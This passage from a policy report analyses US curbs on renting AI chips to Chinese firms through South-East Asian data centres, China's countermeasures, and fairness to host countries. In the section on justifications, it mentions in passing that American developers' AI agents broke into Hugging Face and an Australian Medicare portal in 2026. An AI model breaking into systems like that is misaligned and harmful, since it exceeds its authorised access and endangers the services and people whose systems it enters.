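Sources disagree about how much business the operators could lose. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. But a source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok, which ByteDance owns, accounts for less than 40% of DayOne's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and uses ordinary processors there, not AI chips. If so, the rule wouldn't affect most of TikTok's business with DayOne. ChinaTalk's higher figure for DayOne, 69%, could also be right, because it is a share of current revenue, while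 the bookings include capacity that isn't earning revenue yet. The 90% figure is harder to assess because the sources didn't explain what they were counting.

### How much could Malaysia lose?

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, thinks Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia. In its worst case, the restrictions would cut the country's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. In an economy of about RM2 trillion, the loss would be close to RM4 billion, or $1 billion.

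This looks small for an industry that accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total. That is probably partly because much of the money pays for imported chips and servers. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a postponed delivery lowers investment and imports by about the same amount and leaves GDP nearly unchanged. Companies also spread spending on an approved project over several years.

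A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was gloomier than CIMB. He told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, half of it for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity was therefore reserved in anticipation of future demand, and losing it would do less harm than losing a tenant who already pays rent.

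The opposing view is that demand will hold. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says the big cloud companies in the country are mostly Western and that data centres do much besides AI. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), analysts at Kenanga, an investment bank, expect demand to stay strong but shift towards American customers. They say American companies that can't build fast enough at home may build in Malaysia. RHB, another investment bank, expects chip orders for centres already under construction to remain largely intact for six to 12 months.

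Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different companies. Kenanga follows builders whose clients are mostly Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so its forecast is weak evidence about an independent operator with Chinese tenants. American demand is also well documented for only part of the market. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports that companies headquartered in the United States account for about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts of electricity that data centres in Malaysia had contracted for by June, and that the other users are "less clear".

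### Who gains?

American cloud companies gain most directly, since they can import chips without the licence that their local competitors need. They also have an advantage in finding sites. Digital Realty, which has 50 megawatts to let in Singapore, may favour tenants who can import chips easily. Hendrichs says that local telephone companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own their chips lose out, although they can still rent from an American cloud.

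Chinese chipmakers gain customers who have fewer alternatives. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint calls the loss of rented chips a severe short-term bottleneck for Chinese technology companies but a long-term push towards Chinese hardware. In November 2025, Beijing had already told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). How soon Chinese chipmakers benefit depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

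### Why would a company refuse a lawful customer?

Overcompliance means turning away business that the law allows, for fear of making a mistake. A seller that cares only about profit will accept a customer if

m > p × L

where m is the profit on the sale, p is the chance that the customer turns out to be a front for a restricted company, and L is what the seller would then lose.

Suppose a reseller earns $2 million on an order of servers and would lose $400 million if BIS barred it from handling American chips. It refuses any buyer with more than a 0.5% chance of being a front. If it knows that one of its 100 buyers is a front but can't tell which, each has a 1% chance of being the front, so it turns away all 100, including the 99 lawful ones.

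The reseller could investigate its buyers instead. A $100,000 check makes sense if it lowers the chance to 0.1%, because the expected loss falls from $4 million to $400,000. But the profit from selling a hospital a single server might not cover the cost of the check. Overcompliance therefore affects small buyers most, and regulators do little to correct it because they rarely punish companies for refusing legitimate customers.

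There are signs of this in the autumn of 2026, though none is conclusive:

- **Banks.** The banker in Kuala Lumpur has stopped all new deals, including presumably those with no Chinese tenants. He also said that his bank wouldn't want to finance a blacklisted company, although a listing doesn't forbid loans. But a bank has an ordinary reason to avoid a borrower that can't buy chips, which is that it may not be repaid.
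- **American clouds.** Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expects American cloud companies to refuse them anyway, especially if they are competitors. This is a forecast. Oracle did drop its lease with Tencent, but reportedly after US officials had raised concerns, so it was responding to more than its own fear of a mistake.
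- **Chip factories.** TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused shipments to phone makers, which are unlikely to be training frontier models. The pause could be overcompliance, or it could be the time the factories need to gather the evidence that BIS now wants.

A bank's or reseller's record of refusals before and after 19 November would be much better evidence. Overcompliance is likely, given that some Chinese and Turkish banks refused ordinary Russian payments in early 2024, but its extent here is unknown.

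### China's legal tools

China has been preparing for this kind of American rule. On 13 April 2026 it published Decree 835, a set of regulations against foreign states' "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) explains that nobody may enforce or help enforce such a measure, and that Chinese companies harmed by one may sue those who do.

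China's Ministry of Justice first decides whether a foreign measure is improper. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) lists the factors the ministry considers, including whether the measure conforms to international law, how closely the foreign state is connected to the conduct it regulates, and how much harm China suffers. The ministry can then order people not to comply with the measure. Anyone who violates the order may be put on a Malicious Entity List and face fines, frozen assets or a ban on receiving data from China.

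The Remote Access Rule would be an obvious target for the decree. Xinhua said in April that China could use the decree against secondary sanctions and against export controls that cover foreign goods because of their American content, according to the Reuters timeline in The Straits Times. Section 744.24 goes further than such controls usually do, because it removes the allowance for small amounts of American content.

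A companion regulation, Decree 834, protects supply chains. The authorities can investigate a foreign company that cuts off Chinese customers, and can restrict its trade or investment in China. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could be enough to start an investigation.

China has used Decree 835 sparingly so far. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026), which summarises a 30 November advisory from three US government departments and offices, mentions two cases. In May and August, the Ministry of Justice forbade people to assist European Union investigations involving Nuctech, a security-equipment company, and the online retailer JD.com. Separately, the Ministry of Commerce has issued its first order blocking American sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China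 issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

China can also retaliate through trade. On 5 August 2026, it responded to American restrictions on Chinese technology and goods by tightening controls on drone exports to the United States and banning dealings with seven American organisations (Global Times, 2026). The same day, it suspended factory inspections by American certification bodies and began a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers that run foreign software (Global Times, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the response "generally restrained".

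China's strongest tool is its control of minerals. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and both governments then suspended their measures. This is the best evidence that retaliation can undo an American export control. But China might hesitate to retaliate this way again, because new controls on minerals would end a truce that has kept the Affiliates Rule out of force for a year.

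### What has China done since its threat of 17 November?

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that the country would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesman called the US chip export rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China often uses that phrase for the kind of measure Decree 835 covers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention chips.

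By early December China had announced no countermeasure that it linked to the rule. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need.

On 30 November China announced export controls on certain legged robots. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) attributes them to the robots' military uses. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. They are unlikely to be the threatened countermeasure, because when China retaliated in August it said what it was retaliating against. China also bore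 some of the cost of the controls. Shares in the robot maker Unitree, which earns 40% of its revenue abroad, fell 8% the next day, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*.

The ministry criticised the rule again on 1 December in a statement about the American advisory, but did not say how it would respond (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) gives the statement at length).

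The likeliest explanation is that China is still hoping for a deal. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing sees Trump as its best chance of stopping further controls and should negotiate before the two leaders meet again in Miami in mid-December. Several deadlines follow soon afterwards:

| Date | What happens unless someone changes it |
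|---|---|
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot controls take effect |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce ends, and with it China's pause on its additional rare-earth controls and the American pause on the Affiliates Rule |
| 18 January 2027 | BIS stops accepting comments on the Remote Access Rule |
| 27 January 2027 | China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States returns |
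| 17 February 2027 | Operators that already serve large Chinese customers must have a licence |

China's restraint in November is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in January. It can keep its threat in reserve until the truce ends, and by then a new Congress will have met. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational then, and China to fall back on rare earths.

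### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose an operator in Johor has 1,000 B200s and rents 600 of them to a company headquartered in Shanghai, under a three-year contract that began in early 2026. The tenant has access to 21.6 million TPP, over the American threshold of 12 million, so the operator needs a BIS licence by 17 February. Because the tenant uses more than half of the site, BIS would say that the original delivery needed a licence too.

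If the operator rents out its chips at $3 an hour each (an assumption), the contract is worth about $15.8 million a year. It has four main choices:

| Choice | Under American rules | Under Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence and keep the tenant | Lawful if BIS approves in time | Giving BIS the tenant's details might count as helping to enforce the rule |
| Cut the tenant to 333 chips | No licence needed under section 744.24 | The tenant loses 267 chips and might sue |
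| End the contract | No licence needed under section 744.24 | The tenant might sue, and the authorities might investigate |
| Carry on without a licence | BIS may refuse new chips or list the operator | No obvious breach |

The risk in the first row has precedent. In the Nuctech and JD.com cases, China's Ministry of Justice barred people from assisting a foreign investigation. If it made a similar order about the Remote Access Rule, the operator couldn't answer BIS's questions about its customer without defying China. The ministry hasn't announced a finding that the rule is improper, so for now it's less clear whether answering would defy China.

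The American advisory warns that China may punish due diligence under Decree 834, which could include checking who owns the tenant. But according to Mondaq, the decree doesn't forbid legitimate checks and mainly raises the risk for companies that break China's existing data and security laws when collecting information there. The operator would be safer asking the tenant for its shareholder records than sending an investigator to China.

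Cutting the tenant to 333 chips is probably the operator's cheapest choice if the tenant agrees. The operator gives up about $7 million a year, less what it earns from renting the other 267 chips to someone else. If the tenant doesn't agree, it could sue for breach of contract, and whether an American rule excuses the operator would depend on the contract and its governing law.

Most operators in this position will obey the United States, because BIS can deny them the next generation of chips, while China can mainly deny them access to a market they may not sell in. An operator has more to fear from China if it has Chinese shareholders or buys its transformers and cooling equipment there. So does a multinational with large businesses in both countries. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns such companies about conflicting requirements, and *PRC Rules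 on Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines what the decree means for foreign-invested banks in China. Malaysia's government has sided with the United States on this question, with Johari telling operators to follow American rules or leave.

### Do the restrictions make AI safer?

One argument for the restrictions is that scarce computing power slows dangerous work. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured this, and the benefit depends on whose work it slows. Chinese models trail the best American ones, so delaying Chinese developers doesn't hold back the most capable models in the world. It could still help if the main danger comes from capable models that anyone can download, which Chinese developers often release. A longer lead might also let American developers spend more time on safety, but the rule doesn't require them to. An international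 limit on frontier training would slow the leading developers as well.

A shortage of chips could also make a developer less careful. Safety tests use computing power too, and a company that has lost a third of its chips may cut the tests before it cuts the training run.

Critics worry that training will move to places outsiders can't observe. A Chinese company that trains in Johor on Nvidia chips leaves records with a Malaysian operator, an electricity supplier and perhaps an American server maker. If it trains on Huawei chips in China, hardly anyone outside the country can tell how large the run was. Losing those records would matter a great deal to inspectors under an international limit, but the records in Johor show little beyond who rented the chips, how many and for how long. The move will also be slow while Chinese chips are scarce, so for the next year or so the rule is more likely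 to reduce Chinese training than to hide it.

Oversight may improve in the host countries. Malaysia is drafting a law that would require disclosure of who operates each data centre, where it is, how much electricity it uses and how many imported AI chips it contains. An inspector could use the same information to look for training runs that exceed a limit, whatever the developer's nationality.

China's own export controls could help or harm safety abroad. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes China's October proposal to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. The list would ban the export of certain AI tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, which would make other countries safer. It would also ban offering foreigners large models trained on what China calls its "core data", which would prevent researchers abroad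 from testing those models.

The effect on diplomacy may matter more than any of these. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks between the two governments on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because China sees a fight inside the US administration and doesn't know whom to talk to. The signs from the Shenzhen summit were more encouraging. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though he also told the other leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

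## Are the penalties fair to non-aligned countries, and what precedent do they set?

BIS singled out Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026, and none of them has refused to cooperate. They are non-aligned in the sense that they haven't sided with the United States or China on AI and chip policy. (Thailand and Brazil are "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, but that status mostly concerns arms sales.) All five depend on American chips, so their public statements probably understate how much they object.

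### What the five governments have said and done

Singapore has offered the most cooperation. On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate checks by US authorities on companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a news digest compiled partly by AI. Wong said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use it to get round them. He also pointed out that most chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but according to the digest only 1% of the chips were in use there. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology.

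In July 2025, before the rule, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving or crossing the country. Its trade ministry promised "strict legal action" against anyone circumventing export controls. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* called the permit requirement effectively an extension of the American controls.

After the November rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. But he said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants trading or re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, and would need shipping manifests before acting. His statement covers chips that leave Malaysia, whereas section 744.24 mainly targets chips that stay there and serve Chinese customers. According to The Straits Times, the second finance minister told Bloomberg a week later that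 Malaysia hadn't approved the shipments in question, which leaves open whether they happened.

In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called her country a friend of the United States that had "consistently positioned" itself as non-aligned, and said it used its chips in accordance with international law. On 27 November she announced three measures: a common position across ministries, stronger enforcement against misuse of data centres, and talks with Washington. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) also reports that she urged operators to know their customers and their "workload", meaning what the chips are computing. The American rule mostly concerns who the customer is, but an inspector enforcing a limit on frontier training would need to know the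 workload.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer checks on data centres that import advanced chips, and action if they re-export them. She also wanted talks with Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming", according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

Brazil's government considered contesting the rule or negotiating over it, but it had caused little alarm inside the executive, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. Two ministers now lead a task force to measure the effects. In a note, the government stressed that the United States was requiring authorisation and hadn't imposed a ban.

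### India and the United Arab Emirates

India isn't on the list, although C4ADS traced smuggled Nvidia chips through India as well as Malaysia. The reason may be that Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power in South-East Asia and very little in India, which has required government approval for Chinese investment since 2020. If so, BIS could say that. India's ties to America are a less likely explanation. India has been in Group A:5, the more trusted export-control group, since 2018, and in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. But BIS listed Singapore, which had joined Pax Silica two months before India did.

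The Emirates got better terms partly by moving away from China. Under American pressure, G42, the country's leading AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The July 2026 deal then added matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Indonesia could hardly afford such investments, and a country that moves away from China to get better terms is no longer quite non-aligned.

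### Do the hosts' objections hold up?

The hosts had no part in writing the American rule. This is a weak objection for chips not yet sold, since sellers seldom let customers draft the terms, but a stronger one where BIS tries to influence a host's own laws. Liu Han-Wei of Singapore Management University told CNA that the rule "links licensing decisions to the effectiveness of each country's own export controls", so Thai officials have to meet a standard that Thai voters cannot change. A treaty would answer the objection for the countries that signed it, though perhaps not fully. Under the Berkeley draft, only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, so Malaysia could agree to the limit and then have no vote on who had broken it.

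A rule for a whole country also treats a hospital in São Paulo as a possible smuggler. BIS can reply that front companies are easy to create, so a list of suspect companies is always out of date. That justifies checking unknown buyers, but the same argument applies to India. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the US listed Brazil because of the rapid growth of its data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, and that Washington doesn't accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Data centre growth and Huawei's presence are reasons to watch a country, but they aren't evidence that chips have leaked from it. Under an agreed limit, inspectors could judge each site by the size of its training runs, unless members adopted Trager and colleagues' idea of withdrawing a whole country's certificate.

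The exemption for American-owned companies is the hardest feature to defend. Brazil's software association, ABES, says it could create unequal competition. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that it shows commercial interests are part of the calculation. Chinese state media have an obvious motive for printing that, but ABES has different interests and raises a similar concern. The exemption also may not secure American investment for the hosts. On 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). Under a limit on frontier training, an exemption by ownership would make no sense, because who owns a data centre doesn't change how dangerous a model trained there is.

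Investors also relied on a practice that looked lawful. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, called remote rental "technically legal" but also a grey area. Anyone who built for Chinese tenants after BIS's warning of May 2025 knew that the US government might act, and governments don't usually compensate investors for that kind of risk. The complaint is much stronger against BIS's claim that a 2023 rule already covered rentals, because investors couldn't adapt to a prohibition they learned about three years late.

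A host's losses also depend heavily on when the rules arrive. The vice-chairman of Thailand's data-centre association says in UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局* that Thailand was relatively lucky, because its government had only just begun allocating electricity to data centres and operators could still change their mix of customers. Had it begun six months earlier, they might already have signed contracts with Chinese customers. A treaty could reduce this risk by phasing in its duties, as the Montreal Protocol did when it gave developing countries ten extra years to make their first cuts. But a grace period for frontier runs would defeat the limit's purpose, so members would have to pay hosts for lost business instead.

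The last objection is that poorer countries lose a route to development. In Indonesia, a category made up largely of data centres attracted about $10.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 12.7% of all investment. As in Malaysia, much of that money pays for imported hardware. Singapore can't make this argument because it is one of the world's richest countries.

The objection is more persuasive about using chips than about renting them out. ABES warns that universities and research centres may suffer, and Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says the rule could affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer. A limit that covered only frontier runs would not affect this kind of work. The Berkeley draft would interfere more, because it would require a university with more than 16 H100s' worth of connected chips to put them in a monitored facility.

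### Do the justifications hold up?

A model trained in Johor can do damage anywhere, so other countries have a legitimate interest in what happens there. That is a good argument for an agreed limit, because it applies equally to training in Texas. It is a weaker argument for the American rule, because Section 744.24 covers a Chinese bank's chatbot but not the American developers whose agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal in 2026. If cross-border risk alone justified penalising a host state, Australia would have had a case for penalising the United States.

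A seller may also set conditions. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries, but objects that Brazil's freedom to decide about its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. Both points can be true. A seller's conditions are easier to defend when the buyer can go elsewhere, and when the buyer accepts them at the time of sale. Buyers of advanced chips mostly can't go elsewhere, and a Malaysian company that bought its chips outright in 2024 never agreed to conditions added later. Members of a training club would have the same difficulty justifying new conditions on chips they had already sold to outsiders.

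The claim that local enforcement was weak fits some hosts better than others:

- **Singapore.** It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested too. It then got very little help from Supermicro, the American server maker it believes was involved, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's home ministry says the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to assist despite repeated requests (The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).
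- **Indonesia.** Police confirmed that the FBI had asked them to investigate suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed. They denied having searched anything, although The Straits Times had reported that officers searched the company's local office and found server racks but no GPUs. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) gives both accounts.
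- **Malaysia.** It had a permit system, but on its own minister's account the suspect shipments went ahead without approval.

Even poor enforcement breached no duty to Washington, whereas members of an agreed limit would have promised to supervise their data centres.

The remaining justification is that hosts profit from other people's restraint. In 1955 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit when others obey common rules owe them the same obedience in return. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can obligate you by giving you a benefit you never asked for. His objection would apply to a host outside a training limit that merely enjoyed a safer world. But a host that rents chips to a developer the members have turned away seeks the benefit, so it is much closer to Hart's case.

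The argument fails for the present American controls, because they restrict a rival's access to chips while American developers continue frontier training. The controls also let Chinese companies rent chips in Dallas. Malaysia may be profiting from the policy, but it isn't benefiting from a sacrifice that the United States and everyone else are making.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known attempt to make unequal access to a dangerous technology acceptable. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and requires members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing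 areas. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Non-aligned countries helped to win these promises. Brazil, India, Mexico and five others sat on the committee that negotiated the text, and Mexico proposed some of the language on cooperation. But taking part in the negotiations didn't guarantee consent. Brazil didn't join until 1998, and India has never joined.

Article IV is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't oblige any particular supplier to sell a reactor. Members have also argued for decades over whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enriching uranium, since the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. A right to peaceful AI would raise a similar dispute, because the same chips can train a model for medicine or one for cyberattacks.

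Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor it, which gives some support to American conditions on chips. But the treaty also recognises those countries' right to peaceful nuclear technology in return. In 2026 the host states have no such right to chips, although Singapore has offered to admit inspectors and Indonesia is urging its operators to check customers.

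A limit on frontier training could be fairer than the nuclear treaty, because it would bind the United States and China as well. But American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, so the limit would partly preserve their lead. Countries without frontier developers would have good reason to demand something like the treaty's Article IV, perhaps guaranteed chips for work below the limit.

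India's later history shows how a bargain can weaken. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus what its members may sell and on what terms. From 1992 the group required buyers other than the five nuclear powers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. India refused, and it tested weapons again in 1998.

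On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from that requirement. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and did not have to open the other eight reactors to inspectors.

Supporters of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India thought that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting only a few. Critics replied that India had obtained nuclear trade without accepting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get the same thing. The group also exempted one named country instead of setting criteria that any outsider could meet. Pakistan wanted similar terms and didn't get them, and China went on building reactors there, claiming that an agreement made before it joined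 the group allowed this.

The American deal with the Emirates has the same weakness, since it gives one partner terms that Thailand can't apply for. If members of an agreement to limit training made such deals, every important host would have a reason to stay out and wait for its own deal.

### Votes at the United Nations

Most UN members say they oppose economic pressure that the Security Council hasn't authorised. Nearly every year the General Assembly adopts a resolution against "unilateral coercive measures", usually with more than 120 votes in favour and about 50 against, including those of the United States, the EU countries and most of their allies. In June 2025 the Assembly created an annual day against such measures by 116 votes to 51, with six abstentions. The yearly vote against the American embargo on Cuba is more lopsided, though it narrowed from 187–2 in 2024 to 165–7 in 2025.

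These votes don't make the November measures unlawful. The resolutions aren't binding, and they are poor evidence of a customary rule because the countries that impose most sanctions reject them. Other countries' practice is also mixed. China voted with the majority while restricting its mineral exports, and in 2022 Singapore imposed export controls and banking restrictions on Russia without a Security Council decision.

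Whether the American measures count as coercion depends on the measure. The Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, adopted without a vote, forbids economic pressure meant to make another state subordinate "the exercise of its sovereign rights". A refusal to sell chips hardly fits that description, but restricting imports of Malaysian furniture until Malaysia changed how it supervises data centres would fit much better. An agreed limit would avoid the charge of coercion among its members, who would have consented to the penalties, but a tariff on non-members would still be unilateral in the Assembly's sense.

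### What if China set the same conditions?

China has already copied the method. In October 2025 it announced that certain foreign-made products, including some magnets, would need a Chinese export licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Malaysian company would need a licence to sell a $10 magnet containing two cents' worth of these metals, which is 0.2% of its value. China also adopted its own versions of the foreign direct product rule and the 50% rule, and planned to review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The trade truce suspended these controls before most of them took effect.

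The United States and China both claim the right to control a product made abroad because of what went into it, and both cite national security, although the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese plan a "global supply-chain power grab". A host country that accepts this claim from the United States has no principled reason to reject it from China, and in practice it will probably obey whichever supplier can harm it more.

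Suppose China sold Huawei chips to an operator in Jakarta on condition that the operator gave American companies no more than 12 million TPP anywhere in its network. The American rule would already limit what the operator could provide to Chinese companies. If it had bought chips from both countries, it would have to turn away large American and Chinese customers, or split into two companies with separate buildings and pass the cost of the duplication on to Indonesian customers.

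Conditions on models would vary more in force. China could cut off a foreign company's access to an online model at once, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. Minerals would give it more power, because a factory uses up its gallium and has to buy more.

We can therefore check any condition by asking what happens if the other country adopts it too. If both countries forbid the use of their chips to serve weapons laboratories, or require operators to record who rents the chips, a host can obey both. If each forbids large sales of computing power to the other's companies, a host that buys chips from both loses its largest customers. A host can obey both countries if each sets a FLOP limit that applies to all developers.

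### Six tests for the November measures

The hosts' objections can be turned into tests that don't depend on one's opinion of American policy. The table applies these tests to the licence requirement for the five countries and to section 744.24, the worldwide rule on large customers from China and other restricted countries.

| Test | Five-country licence requirement | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
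| Notice: could people comply in time? | No, except for goods already on their way | Partly, with 90 days for existing customers |
| Evidence: are there specific published reasons? | Not in detail for each country | Yes, the operator can check the facts that trigger it |
| Appeal: can someone else review a decision? | Only inside BIS, and only for companies | Only inside BIS |
| Proportion: does the burden fit the risk? | No, it covers a single server | Partly, but it covers harmless uses |
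| A way out: is it clear what ends the restriction? | No | Yes, the operator can reduce what it provides |
| Shared benefits: do hosts get something back? | Not so far | No |

BIS filed the text on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. A long warning would have let buyers stockpile chips, so acting quickly was defensible for new orders. The lack of clear guidance for cloud providers is harder to excuse. According to The Thaiger, Washington still hadn't clearly explained how they should apply for a licence as of 27 November, although their 90 days had begun.

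BIS could publish a short statement of reasons for each country without revealing its intelligence, which would let governments correct mistakes. When the United States blacklisted several South-East Asian companies in November, it described three as Malaysian, but Malaysia's government says only two are.

A company refused a licence can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, so the agency reviews its own decision. A country has no formal appeal and has to rely on diplomacy, which favours the well connected. Singapore's digital minister met the under secretary within days, while Thailand's vice minister was still saying that her government would have to talk to Washington.

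BIS could fix the problem of proportion, with little added risk of smuggling, by exempting one eight-chip server per buyer. The Brazilian hospital would then get its server. An eight-chip H100 server has a TPP of 126,656, so a smuggler would need 95 separate front companies to gather 12 million TPP this way. BIS could also require each buyer to register, which would make the front companies easier to spot.

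BIS could offer each country a way out of the penalties through an action plan like those for countries on the money-laundering grey list. Singapore might finish such a plan quickly. To pass the last test, BIS could guarantee a quota of chips to universities, hospitals and local operators in any country that completed its plan. The "trusted access" talks with Singapore could produce a first version of this arrangement, but the other four hosts would benefit only if Washington offered them the same terms.
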